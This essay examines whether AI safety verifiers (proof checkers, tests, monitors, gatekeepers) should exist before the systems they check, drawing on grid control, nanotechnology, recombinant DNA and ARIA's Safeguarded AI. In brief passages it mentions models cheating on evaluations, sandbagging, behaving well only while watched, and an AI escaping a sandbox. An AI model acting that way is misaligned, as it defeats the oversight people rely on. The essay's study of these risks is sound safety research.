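# Building the safety verifier before the unsafe system: arguments about the order of AI development

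## What a safety verifier is and what "first" means

A safety verifier is any tool or procedure that checks whether an AI system, or something the system has produced, meets a safety requirement. Aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices have to pass strict certification before anyone uses them, and many researchers want comparable checks for advanced AI. They disagree about whether the verifier should exist before the system it will check.

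Suppose an AI agent (a language model that can operate software) reads an equipment alarm on an electricity grid and proposes switching off a power line. That could be harmless, or it could push the line's current onto neighbouring lines and overload them. The agent has no access to the switch, so its proposal goes to a separate program, which simulates the grid after the change and releases the command only if the simulated grid stays within its limits. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) describes a prototype of this arrangement, built for a standard test network with 14 nodes and 20 lines. The program checks that the network stays connected, that no line carries more than its rating, that the generators stay in range and that cuts to customers' supply stay below a cap. If a proposal fails, the program leaves the grid unchanged and refers the decision to a human operator or a backup controller,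 with a list of the limits the command would have broken.

Here the agent is the *checked system* and the simulating program is the *verifier*. The verifier's list of limits is the *specification*, which states what counts as safe. The verifier is also a *gatekeeper*, because nothing the agent proposes takes effect without a pass. A *false pass* is a verdict of "safe" on something unsafe, which on a grid may mean an overloaded line. A *false alarm* is a verdict of "unsafe" on something safe, which prevents the operator from taking a useful action.

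*Validation* means measuring how often a verifier is right, on cases where someone already knows the answer. (Engineers also use the word for checking that a product serves its purpose.) Rafy ran 500 trials with a random generator that favoured unsafe actions. The generator produced 421 unsafe actions, and the program blocked them all. Rafy points out that this is limited evidence, because the same model of the grid was used to label the proposals and to check them. Rafy then made the "true" grid differ from the verifier's model. When the load at each node differed from the measured load by up to 20%, 5.6% of the unsafe actions passed. When every line could bear 20% less than the program assumed, 30% passed. The program raised no false alarms in these runs. Wider safety margins would reduce the false passes but would also block some safe actions.

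The chance that a passed action is unsafe depends on both the verifier's false-pass rate and how often the agent proposes unsafe actions. Suppose a verifier passes 30% of unsafe actions and all safe ones. If 84 of every 100 proposed actions are unsafe, about 25 unsafe actions pass, along with 16 safe ones. If only 6 are unsafe, about 2 unsafe actions pass, along with 94 safe ones.

Grid operators have not reached this stage in practice. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reports that utilities use AI to forecast demand and rank maintenance jobs, and that outputs nobody can audit are holding back wider use. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex*, a project on coordinating electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries with AI, likewise attributes the lack of industrial adoption to missing safety guarantees. A tutorial, *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart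 Grids* (2026), recommends much the same division of labour as Rafy's, with the language model interpreting requests and explaining results, and conventional solvers enforcing the physical limits.

A verifier depends heavily on its specification. An engineer can write down line ratings as numbers, but "harmful advice" is much harder to specify. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define a safety specification as a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. They concede that a chatbot's advice would be very hard to cover, since its harm depends on countless facts about the world and people dispute the borderline cases. Manheim (2023), in *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, went further and argued that a verdict of "safe" has no meaning without some standard. Manheim's example was a metal rod, which can pass or fail only against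 a stated load and temperature. Commenters objected that the rod is equally strong whether or not anyone has written a standard for it, and that a failed attempt to provoke dangerous behaviour is still some evidence of safety. Manheim granted the point about the rod and narrowed the thesis to what people can reasonably *claim*. The narrower thesis is hard to dispute and applies to every kind of verifier.

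### The main kinds of verifier

A proof checker is a small program that confirms each step of a formal mathematical proof. The proof might show that a program never leaks a password, or that a controller keeps a power grid stable. Finding such a proof can be extremely hard, but checking it takes little computation. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 thesis of a British research programme, Ammann therefore proposes leaving the search to AI and keeping the checker small and trusted.

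A proof checker gives the strongest assurance available, but only that a formal statement follows from the axioms. Schiller (2026), in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, distinguishes this from whether the checker works correctly and whether the statement means what people think it means. Schiller was responding to a critic who had found an intermediate condition that was true by definition in an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis spanning 175,187 files. Schiller replied that such steps don't invalidate a proof, because the conclusion still follows if a sound checker accepts it. However, the checker can't confirm that the conclusion means what was intended. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) notes that the kernel, the core of the proof checker Lean, "only checks proofs, not statements", and *The Equational Theories Project* (2025)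 says human review is the only safeguard against a wrong statement. For example, a valid proof that no line exceeds its rating offers no protection if someone entered the ratings incorrectly.

The checking program can fail too. On 28 July 2026, Lean (2026) released a fix for a kernel bug that could let a malicious program get a proof of "False" accepted, and any statement follows from "False". An independently written checker did not have this bug, but it had a different one, and a single proof could exploit both.

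Behavioural tests before release are the most common kind of verifier for today's AI models. Testers give the model tasks, or try to provoke it into misbehaving (red-teaming), and record what it does. A failure is solid evidence of a problem, but a pass shows only that these testers found nothing with these inputs. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that OpenAI and outside testers examined ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Some tests aim to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. In the procedure described in *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), a red team lists ways to cause a catastrophe, designs simpler tasks that any such plan would require, and shows that the model fails them even after being trained on them. The conclusion holds only if the red team thought of the strategies that a real attacker, or the model,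 would find.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, note that engineers of critical computer systems typically aim for less than one failure in a billion demands, and that testing alone cannot establish this. To claim such a rate with 95% confidence, a tester would need about three billion trials without failure. The trials would also have to resemble real use, which is doubtful if conditions change or the model can recognise a test (evaluation awareness).

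Monitors watch a system while it runs, for example by reading its written reasoning or reviewing its actions. A pass means that the monitor has detected no problem so far in the activity it can see. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a monitor to catch models cheating during its evaluations. AISI revised it several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated its miss rate on examples of cheating hand-picked by staff. Because the monitor could still miss cases, AISI treats its counts as a minimum. Some monitors only report an action after it happens, while a gatekeeper can prevent it. Bloomfield and Rushby favour guards that are much simpler than the AI they surround, since engineers can examine a simple guard by conventional means. But they note that a guard for a self-driving car needs AI itself to recognise other vehicles.

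Interpretability means inspecting a model's neural network for the causes of its behaviour. In principle, it could detect what tests and monitors miss, such as a model that behaves well only while it waits for an opportunity to misbehave. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a specification under which an AI never gives advice that it "believes" to be harmful. Checking this would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of the network, which they regard as difficult for opaque systems. Clymer and colleagues thought in 2024 that safety arguments based on interpretability would probably need fundamental research advances. Passing such an inspection shows only that inspectors did not find the internal pattern they were looking for. They need separate evidence that the pattern corresponds to, say, deception or a belief about harm.

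### Built, validated, relied on

Finishing a verifier, measuring its error rates, and starting to act on its verdicts are three separate events. They can happen years apart, and not necessarily in that order, but people arguing about what should come first in AI development tend to treat them as one.

Mathematicians relied on Lean before its validation was complete. They were already trusting its kernel, in the Equational Theories Project among others, before the bug of July 2026 came to light. AISI's monitor could not be validated until the systems it checks existed, because models had to cheat before staff could collect examples of cheating. Validation can also be a research project itself. In December 2025 AISI published the results of an "auditing game" that evaluated ten methods for detecting sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance by a model. Rafy's program has been built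 and has had some validation in simulation, but Rafy lists several remaining requirements for field use, including accurate equipment limits.

Reliance depends partly on other people. Ammann observes that a proof is valuable only to the extent that other parties will act on it, and that a regulator who did not produce the proof needs good reason to think it applies to the system actually in use. Reliance is also limited in time. Clymer and colleagues tie each safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, to a fixed period of deployment, and they would require a new assessment before that period is extended.

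"Verifier first" can therefore mean at least three things. It can mean that the tool exists before the system does, which a developer could satisfy with a tool nobody has tried. It can mean that researchers know the tool's error rates before the system exists, which is much harder because the test cases have to come from somewhere other than the system itself. Or it can mean that nobody relies on the system until they have a verdict they are prepared to act on, even if that verdict stops its release. Manheim describes an engineering sequence of specification, creation, verification and validation, and then deployment. This sequence puts checking after creation but before use, so a person can fully endorse it without seeing any need to build the verifier before the system.

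"Verification" also has two meanings. Trager (2025), in *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments*, distinguishes checking a system that one controls from checking a system that someone else controls, where the other party may be trying to show that it has kept an agreement. A developer can inspect the inside of its own model and repeat tests at will. A government checking whether a rival has honoured a limit on AI development has no such access, and it faces problems of trust as well as technical ones. Trager cares about the second task because of competition. If a new technique makes AI safer at every level of performance, rivals may use the gain to increase performance and end up with less safety than the technique allowed. They can avoid this if each can confirm that the others are holding back too. The grid program does only the first task, since it judges proposed commands and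 gives no information about what another country's grid operator is doing.

Views on the right order fall into three groups. Supporters of the verifier-first view think people should build and test ways to check a dangerous kind of AI system before anyone builds the system. Others think researchers should develop the checks alongside the models and revise them as the models change. A third group thinks AI systems should do much of the work of building the verifiers, and may in time judge the safety of other AI systems.

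## The case for building the verifier first

An early version of the verifier-first view appears in *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book about nanotechnology by the engineer K. Eric Drexler. Drexler expected that people would eventually build "assemblers", molecular machines that could put together almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. An assembler that escaped could multiply like a bacterium, and an army could design one to do so.

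One of the two safeguards Drexler proposed was the sealed assembler laboratory, a tiny closed workshop in which a researcher could build anything but from which only information could leave. *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, a later restatement from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, explains why this might work. To a device a thousandth of a millimetre across, a wall one centimetre thick is like a wall kilometres thick around a person, and a spark of static electricity would incinerate the device. Researchers could therefore experiment freely inside the laboratory, but devices meant for use outside would still need approval.

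The other safeguard was the "active shield", a defence made of machines that would hunt down dangerous replicators much as white blood cells hunt bacteria. Drexler wanted shields in place before such replicators could spread. But engineers would need assemblers to build the shields, even if they did much of the design work in advance. Drexler therefore put the defence after the technology's invention and before its general release.

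It was hard to say in advance whether active shields would work, because neither the shields nor the attackers they were meant to stop existed to be tested. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became prominent for warnings about AI, had called active shields "a pipe dream" because they might stop malfunctioning assemblers but would always lose to military ones. Anders Sandberg replied in a mailing-list message, *Re: Major Technologies* (Sandberg 1999). He was working on an analysis and found the outcome less clear, since an effective attacker and an effective immune system both looked difficult to build.

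### From nanotechnology to AI

The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this preference about nanotechnology into a general policy. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) argued that nobody can reliably ban a technology with large commercial potential, and that for something like a self-copying weapon, a single breach of the ban could be fatal. It argued that people have more influence over how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps over their order. Bostrom therefore recommended *differential technological development*: slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. For example, he wanted defences against nanotechnology in place before many independent powers could attack with it, and work on vaccines, sensors and diagnostics to run ahead of work on biological weapons. *Notes on Differential Technological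 Development* (Nielsen, 2024) credits Bostrom's paper with the term, though not with the concept.

Building the verifier first can involve speeding up the verifier as well as delaying the unsafe system, and speeding up is easier to arrange. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *AI Tools for Existential Security*, observe that one group can often speed up a protective tool by itself, whereas delaying a dangerous capability may need everyone's consent. If the tool and the capability are due at about the same time, even a small speed-up could change which comes first. They suggest having datasets, supporting software and willing users ready early, so that a protective tool comes into use as soon as AI is good enough to run it.

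In a 2002 paper, Bostrom listed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, among the technologies to speed up. He argued that people would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that a superintelligence could help with the dangers of nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little about the dangers of superintelligence. He kept this preference in *Superintelligence* (2014), under the heading "Preferred order of arrival", adding that a superintelligence could virtually eliminate natural risks such as asteroid impacts and pandemics. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a map of the book's arguments, presents its principle of differential technological development as mainly about slowing technologies that raise existential risk. But the book also says people need to solve the *control problem*, how to make a superintelligence do what its makers intend, before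 they create one.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* opens with a fable about whether safety work should come first. A flock of sparrows decides to raise an owl as a helper. A sparrow named Scronkfinkle wants to learn how to tame owls first, but most of the flock flies off to look for an egg. The few who stay behind find it very hard to work out how to tame an owl, especially with none to practise on. Bostrom leaves the story unfinished. The fable illustrates both the verifier-first view and the main practical objection to it.

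Waiting for the solution carries its own risk. Bostrom separates *state risk*, which accumulates as long as the world stays in a certain condition, from *step risk*, which comes with a single transition. According to *Superintelligence 27*, part of a reading-group guide to the book, Bostrom judged the state risk before advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk of creating it. Suppose, for illustration, that the state risk of catastrophe is 0.1% a year and the step risk is 10%. Counting only the chance of survival, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if the extra preparation brings the step risk below about 9.1%. If the state risk is 1% a year, the step risk must fall below about 0.5%. So the case for waiting depends heavily on an estimate that nobody can make with confidence. The guide mentions one doubt about Bostrom's estimate, based on the "Great Filter", the hypothesis that something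 stops most civilisations from spreading through space. Bostrom returned to the question of delay in a 2026 paper.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro came closer to proposing a verifier. His slides *Design Principles for Safe AGI* (2011) describe a chain of artificial general intelligence (AGI) systems called S1, S2, S3 and so on. People would first build S1, a limited system with safety properties that they can prove on existing hardware. They might prove, for example, that it runs only on specified machines, uses only specified resources, shuts down reliably under stated conditions and improves itself only in permitted ways. They would then use S1 to design better hardware and a less restricted successor, S2, with stronger formal guarantees. S2 would help design S3. Omohundro included AI in the process because smarter systems need deeper safety analysis, which people would struggle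 to do alone.

Two years later Omohundro (2013), in *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward*, compared the plan to building a stone arch. A half-built arch is unstable, so ancient builders first put up a wooden form, laid the stones over it and removed it once the arch could stand. Early AI systems serve as the form by helping people to model human values and construct proofs about more powerful systems. The post drew on a paper later published as *Autonomous technology and the greater human good* (2014). In it, Omohundro argued that military and economic pressures were driving rapid development of autonomous systems, and that these systems would probably behave harmfully unless they were very carefully designed.

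Omohundro concedes in his slides that a proof is only as good as its model of the machine, and that today's hardware was not designed for accurate formal modelling. This is a problem for the plan because S1 has to run on today's hardware, so its guarantee is the weakest in the chain, and every later guarantee rests on it. If each of five stages has a 95% chance of being as safe as its proof implies, and the errors are independent, the chance that all five are sound is about 77%. Better hardware might make later stages more reliable, but it could not repair a mistake in S1 that had already affected the design of S2.

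Drexler, Bostrom and Omohundro each wanted something different to come first. Drexler wanted a defence before general release. Bostrom wanted protective technologies before dangerous ones, and a solution to the control problem before superintelligence. Omohundro wanted each system proved safe before anyone built it. People would check S1 without AI's help, but from S2 onwards AI systems would help construct the proofs, so Omohundro is also a forerunner of those who want AI to build the verifiers.

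### Four arguments

These texts and later ones contain several reasons for building the verifier first. The table separates four of them.

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Serial research | Some steps in building a verifier must follow one another, and extra people cannot shorten them. Little time will remain once a dangerous system is close. | Work on the verifier must start long before the system is close. |
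| Irreversible failure | Some failures would be permanent, so nobody could learn from them and try again. The first use of a system could cause one. | A check must be ready before the first use. |
| Interested designers | Once a system exists, its owners stand to gain from releasing it. They will influence any check that people design from then on. | People should fix the check before the system exists. |
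| Grounds for refusal | A refusal to allow release holds only if both sides accept the reason for it. They will agree more easily before they know whose system it would stop. | People should agree on the check before there is a system to refuse. |

In 2022, Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, made the argument from serial research in reply to researchers who defend making AI more capable on the grounds that their work helps safety even more. In his toy model, making an advanced AI safe takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people work on them. If advanced AI is 26 years away, research that brings it two years closer leaves too little time for the 25-year pieces,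 so the project fails even if that research also completes all 900 divisible person-years.

Soares also gave reasons to expect little time at the end. Several groups tend to make the same discovery at once, researchers publish most of the important ideas before they see a reason for secrecy, and computer security is poor. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, described a similar race in a 2025 essay on interpretability.

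This argument depends on a verifier needing some of the 25-year pieces, and whether it does varies with the kind of verifier. Soares thought that many people could observe the behaviour of existing systems at the same time. With good enough tools, many people could also share the work of studying what happens inside an AI. The slow work is finding the right concepts, such as a theory of minds or of optimisation. The argument is therefore much stronger for a formal specification of harm than for red-teaming.

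Soares's evidence that concepts take decades to develop is historical. Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry both took individuals years of concentrated thought. AI may not be limited to human speed. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis since 1859, and a proof came in November 2026 with the help of AI. But Bernhard Riemann had already stated that problem exactly. No one has yet specified harm that exactly, and doing so may be the slowest part.

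One argument for building the verifier first is that some failures are irreversible. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that existential risks differ from other risks partly because trial and error is futile against them. Writing about nanotechnology, he added that people could not wait for a visible demonstration of the danger, "because it might itself be the end".

The conclusion calls only for a check before the first *use*, so a developer could comply by building the system and keeping it locked up until it is checked. To require the verifier before the system, the argument also needs the premise that building the system is itself dangerous. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) argue in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* that auditing a finished system comes too late, because an advanced AI might improve rapidly during training. They propose a single international laboratory with a monopoly on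 advanced AI and the means to abort training at signs of dangerous capabilities. It would begin with provably safe models no more capable than existing ones, and expand slowly. If it could not prove a model safe, it would stop building and wait for a breakthrough.

Hausenloy and colleagues support this by arguing that regulators control most global hazards, such as biological weapons, without needing anyone to engineer them first. The biological weapons example is historically weak, since several countries had run programmes before the treaty banning such weapons opened for signature in 1972. Their point about training does not depend on this example, but it applies only to systems that could do serious harm before release, so someone has to judge whether a planned system could do so. Hausenloy and colleagues propose using the amount of computing power as a rough guide, and acknowledge that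 more efficient algorithms could make it unreliable.

The argument from interested designers has less direct support in these texts. The closest is Bostrom's discussion of physics experiments with a remote chance of causing a disaster. In 2002, reviews of such experiments were ad hoc and often relied on the integrity of researchers with a personal stake in going ahead. Bostrom suggested a public watchdog with the authority to commission reviews in advance. Most of the benefit would come from the reviews' independence rather than their timing, since a company might write a lenient test years before it has a model to run it on, and an independent body might still write a strict one afterwards.

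The order of development matters only if people write fairer checks when they don't know what the results will be. Medical researchers act on a similar premise when they register a trial's main outcome before seeing the data, so that they can't choose a flattering one later. An outcome such as deaths within a year is meaningful whatever the drug does, but a test written before an AI system exists may not fit the system that arrives. Someone then has to revise the test, knowing which company a strict revision would hurt.

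*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) shows what an agreed ground for refusal might look like. A regulator would set an acceptable level for each kind of risk, and before developing or deploying a high-risk system, a developer would have to present evidence that its activities stay below that level. The paper's illustrative limit for a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons is 1 in 100,000. The approach comes partly from nuclear power, where reactor designers must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years.

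This proposal also shows that the argument rests on the premise that developers may release a system unless someone has an accepted reason to stop them. Wasil and colleagues would reverse that default by making the lack of an accepted check a reason to refuse permission. The regulator would then not need to have a verifier ready, but a developer would need one to get permission. The argument is much stronger where release is the default, as it is for most software, because a regulator without an accepted test can cite only its own doubts.

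A numerical limit on risk is useful only if someone can measure the risk. Wasil and colleagues reported in 2024 that research into models' inner mechanisms had not yet produced findings that would meaningfully strengthen a case for safety, and that there were few formal guarantees for leading models. A regulator applying the limits strictly would have had to refuse almost every system, while one under pressure to approve something might have accepted weak evidence and recorded that the system met the limit.

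### The recombinant DNA precedent

Molecular biologists once put off some experiments until safeguards were ready. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other biologists worried that the altered bacteria might escape and infect people, so Berg held the experiment back.

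In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking researchers around the world to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The letter had no legal force, but by most accounts researchers complied.

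About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most recombinant DNA work could resume behind barriers matched to its estimated risk, but that some experiments should still wait. The barriers were physical, such as sealed cabinets and controlled air pressure, or biological, meaning bacteria too weak to live outside a laboratory. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama in Birmingham, and his group took about a year to make such a bacterium. They named the strain χ1776 for the bicentenary of American independence. It could not build its cell wall without a chemical that is scarce in the human gut, and bile salts killed it.

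On 23 June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a major funder of the research, issued guidelines that prohibited some experiments. For certain others, the guidelines required a host bacterium so weak that no more than one cell in 100 million could maintain the inserted DNA under conditions like those outside the laboratory. NIH certified χ1776 as meeting this standard.

The general pause lasted about seven months, from the letter to the Asilomar conference, and NIH issued its guidelines 23 months after the letter. Some work waited longer because the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT from July 1976 until February 1977. NIH began to relax the guidelines at the start of 1979, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments with the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*.

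The precautions mainly slowed scientists down and made them use special laboratories and awkward materials. The bacterial strain χ1776 grew slowly and was hard to work with. In 1978 a Harvard team led by Walter Gilbert went to a high-security laboratory at Porton Down in England to try to clone the human insulin gene, but found that rat DNA had contaminated the samples. Scientists working with Genentech had meanwhile succeeded with a chemically made gene, which was subject to lighter rules. James Watson came to regret signing the 1974 letter. Nobody has traced an outbreak of disease to the experiments, but that doesn't show that the precautions prevented one, since the experiments may have been harmless anyway.

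The strain χ1776 was a means of containment that would limit the spread of dangerous and harmless DNA alike. A verifier would have been a test that told the two apart. Nobody had such a test when the guidelines came out, so NIH sorted experiments by expert estimates of their danger. NIH did require evidence that the weakened bacteria would die outside the laboratory, but this tested the containment rather than the danger of the experiments.

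Evidence about the danger itself came later, from work done inside the containment. To get it, Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and colleagues at NIH had to make the kind of organism that had caused the worry. They put DNA from polyoma, a virus that infects mice, into weakened *E. coli* in a maximum-security laboratory. They reported in 1979 that mice exposed to the living bacteria did not become infected.

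This limits how far the case supports the verifier-first view. It shows that a small research field, dependent on public funders, can defer risky work for a year or two while people build a safeguard and check that it holds, but not that anyone can build a reliable test of danger before the dangerous thing exists. If anything, the order of events resembles Drexler's sealed laboratory, where researchers make the dangerous thing and learn about it under containment.

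The case doesn't settle the argument from interested designers either. Many of the people who shaped the early rules wanted to do the experiments themselves, yet they wrote strict rules while they knew little about the risk. The later relaxation fits the argument, since by then universities and companies had more to gain from the work. But the evidence of low risk had also grown, and that would have justified relaxing the rules even if nobody had stood to gain.

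The nearest equivalent of χ1776 in AI is a sandbox, a computing environment that limits what a system can reach. Unlike a bacterium, a capable AI system might study its container and look for a way out. Its developers would have to test the sandbox against the system's skill at escaping, which they may be unable to measure until they have built the system.

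## Two programmes that set out to have the verifier ready first

The biologists of the 1970s paused their own experiments while colleagues built a safeguard. Two programmes in AI have instead tried to prepare a verifier while the systems it was meant to check kept improving. One is a British public programme that aims at mathematical proof and the other is Anthropic's interpretability research, and both had changed course by the end of 2026.

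### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 Dalrymple and 16 co-authors, including Omohundro and Ammann, gave the name *guaranteed safe AI* to a family of proposals that each have three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A *specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof, or another quantitative guarantee, that the AI or its output meets the specification if the world model is right.

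This example, with invented numbers, shows how the parts fit together. A town gets its electricity through two parallel lines. An AI agent wants to switch one off for an hour's repair, which would leave the other to carry all the town's electricity.

1. The agent submits its proposal to the gatekeeper.
2. Engineers have already written the specification. The chance that the remaining line carries more than its rating of 120 megawatts (MW) during the repair must be at most 1 in 1,000.
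3. The world model describes what could happen in that hour. Past records give a 99.99% chance that the town's demand will stay at or below 110 MW. A new bus-charging depot could draw anything from 0 to 5 MW on top of that. Nobody has records for the depot, so the model allows every value in the range and assigns no probabilities. Losses add at most 3%.
4. A search program, which may itself be an AI, looks for a proof. Here it needs only one line of arithmetic: (110 + 5) × 1.03 = 118.45, which is below 120. The line can therefore overload only if the town's demand exceeds 110 MW, and the chance of that is at most 1 in 10,000.
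5. A small proof checker confirms each step. The proof, written in a form that the checker accepts, is the *proof certificate*. Anyone with a copy can repeat the check.
6. The gatekeeper compares 1 in 10,000 with the permitted 1 in 1,000 and releases the command. A monitor then watches demand. If it passes 110 MW, the guarantee no longer applies, and a backup controller reconnects the line.

Ammann describes a similar combination of main controller, monitor and backup controller, and wants the certificate to cover the behaviour of all three together.

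Rafy's program simulated the grid with one set of measured loads, which is why some unsafe actions passed when the real loads differed. A proof covers every load in the stated range, but requiring one causes more false alarms. For example, if the depot could draw up to 10 MW, the worst case would be 123.6 MW and no proof would exist, even if the depot was empty that day.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part on a scale, according to how much safety it would provide if it worked.

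| Part | Bottom of the scale | Top of the scale | The power-line repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | None, so assumptions stay hidden in the training data | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world | Level 3, if experts have audited the whole model |
| Specification (0 to 7) | None | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Level 3, a hand-written limit on one property |
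| Verifier (0 to 10) | No quantitative guarantee | A sound limit on the chance of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read | Level 10 |

Ad hoc testing of an AI model is Level 1 on the verifier scale, and a standard set of tests is Level 2. The group thinks strong guarantees need at least Level 8. The repair reaches the top of the scale because the problem is tiny, but its guarantee is only as reliable as the records of the town's demand.

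### Why a certificate can be hard to find and cheap to check

The repair involved a single worst case, but controlling a grid is harder because each state leads to another, and a small error might grow. For such problems engineers use *Lyapunov functions*. A Lyapunov function gives every state a number that falls at each step until the system comes to rest, much as a marble loses height in a bowl. Ammann treats these functions as the standard example of the certificates that the British programme wants.

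Take a toy grid with two variables. Let *x* be the error in the grid's frequency and *y* the surplus of power over demand, both in convenient units. At each step a controller halves both errors, but the surplus also pushes the frequency up:

new *x* = 0.5*x* + *y*
new *y* = 0.5*y*

Suppose the grid starts with *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, and the frequency error must never exceed 2. A simulation gives errors of 0, 1, 1, 0.75 and so on, all within the limit, but it covers only one starting point and a limited time.

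An obvious candidate for a Lyapunov function is *x*² + *y*². It equals 1 at the start and 1.25 after one step, so it fails. The failure means only that the guess was bad, since the grid itself may still be stable. A better guess is *V* = *x*² + 4*y*². In one step *V* changes by

(0.5*x* + *y*)² + 4(0.5*y*)² − *x*² − 4*y*² = −0.75*x*² + *xy* − 2*y*²

and the right-hand side equals −½(*x* − *y*)² − ¼*x*² − 1.5*y*². None of these three terms can be positive, so *V* falls from every state except rest. It starts at 4 and can never rise above that. Because *x*² is never larger than *V*, the frequency error can never exceed 2. The same few lines cover all future time and every starting point where *V* is at most 4.

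A reader can check this by multiplying out the brackets, but the check doesn't show how to find the number 4. The choice of number matters because, if the limit were 1.5, *x*² + 4*y*² would not prove the grid safe, even though the error never exceeds 1. The function *x*² + 2*y*² would prove it safe, because it also falls at every step and starts at 2, which keeps the error below about 1.42.

For a simple system like this one, textbook algebra finds a suitable function. There is no general method for finding one for a large grid controlled by a neural network, and Ammann doubts that anyone could write the proof by hand. Her programme's approach is to train another neural network to act as the Lyapunov function. A bad candidate fails the check, so nobody has to trust the network that produced it. Dalrymple and colleagues estimate that a proof checker needs a few hundred lines of human-written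 code.

Someone still has to show that the function falls from *every* state, which can take an enormous amount of computation when the controller and the function are both large neural networks.

### Objections and replies

A proof that a plan is safe in a world model may not hold in reality if the model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore argue that a world model should include its own uncertainty. In their simple case, the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, so a plan that is provably safe for *n* steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If a grid controller acts every five minutes and ε is 1 in 1,000, the guarantee for one day, or 288 steps, is about 75%. A 90% guarantee for a year would need an ε of about one in a million.

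Engineers have to estimate ε from how often the model has been wrong before, because no proof can supply it. A mathematical guarantee therefore still depends on ordinary validation. The group itself expects powerful AI to create situations without precedent, so this validation is weakest for the newest AI.

The group also argues that an AI could seriously endanger humanity only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, and that this would itself show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. That seems right, but such a model might exist only inside the AI, in a form that no engineer could audit. The verifier-first view requires people to have an accurate model *before* the dangerous system exists, and the argument gives no reason to think they would.

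Human behaviour is especially hard to model, and the paper accepts that an accurate model of it would itself amount to artificial general intelligence. It proposes instead that the model allow a set of possible behaviours and that the proof hold for each of them, as it did for every possible load at the bus depot. If the set is wide enough to be realistic, few useful actions may remain provably safe. The paper's broadest reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes people write them down.

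Another objection is that nobody knows how to specify harm in general. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the system should do, so the difficulty isn't unique to theirs. This is only partly convincing, because a red-teamer can recognise a harmful answer without defining harm. The group makes a stronger case with narrow specifications, such as requiring that DNA synthesisers cannot make certain pathogens or that AI chips work only in a permitted place or for a limited time. It also points out that a whole system can be easier to specify than its parts. Engineers can state that a self-driving car must not hit anyone without defining what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly.

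The authors expect AI to help with broader specifications: it could suggest wordings, criticise them and find cases where two candidates give different answers. If so, part of the verifier will improve only as AI does.

Real systems may also be too large for proof. Formal verification takes a lot of work even for fairly simple software, and leading AI models are far bigger and less orderly. One reply is that engineers can often check the AI's output instead of the AI itself. The certificate for the power-line repair, for instance, required no knowledge of the agent that proposed the repair. Engineers can also split a system into components and prove something about each.

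Ammann cites some practical evidence for this from HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. Its formally verified components withstood sustained attack by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. She adds that proof effort has historically scaled poorly with system size, but she expects AI tools to change that. If proofs took less effort, the objection about size would be weaker, but a specification of harm would still be missing.

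The 2024 proposal already relied on AI to do much of the proving. It suggested training a system only on mathematics and computer science and letting it interact only with a theorem prover, so that it would learn little about the outside world. This system would be less capable than the AI considered dangerous. The order was therefore modest AI, then the verifier, then dangerous AI, with an unknown amount of time to build the verifier.

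### How ARIA changed its plan

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) put this approach into practice with Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that began in mid-2024 and should finish at the end of 2027. Dalrymple was its first director. According to Ammann, the original plan in early 2024 was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and then to pursue a political aim by using that demonstration to help build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

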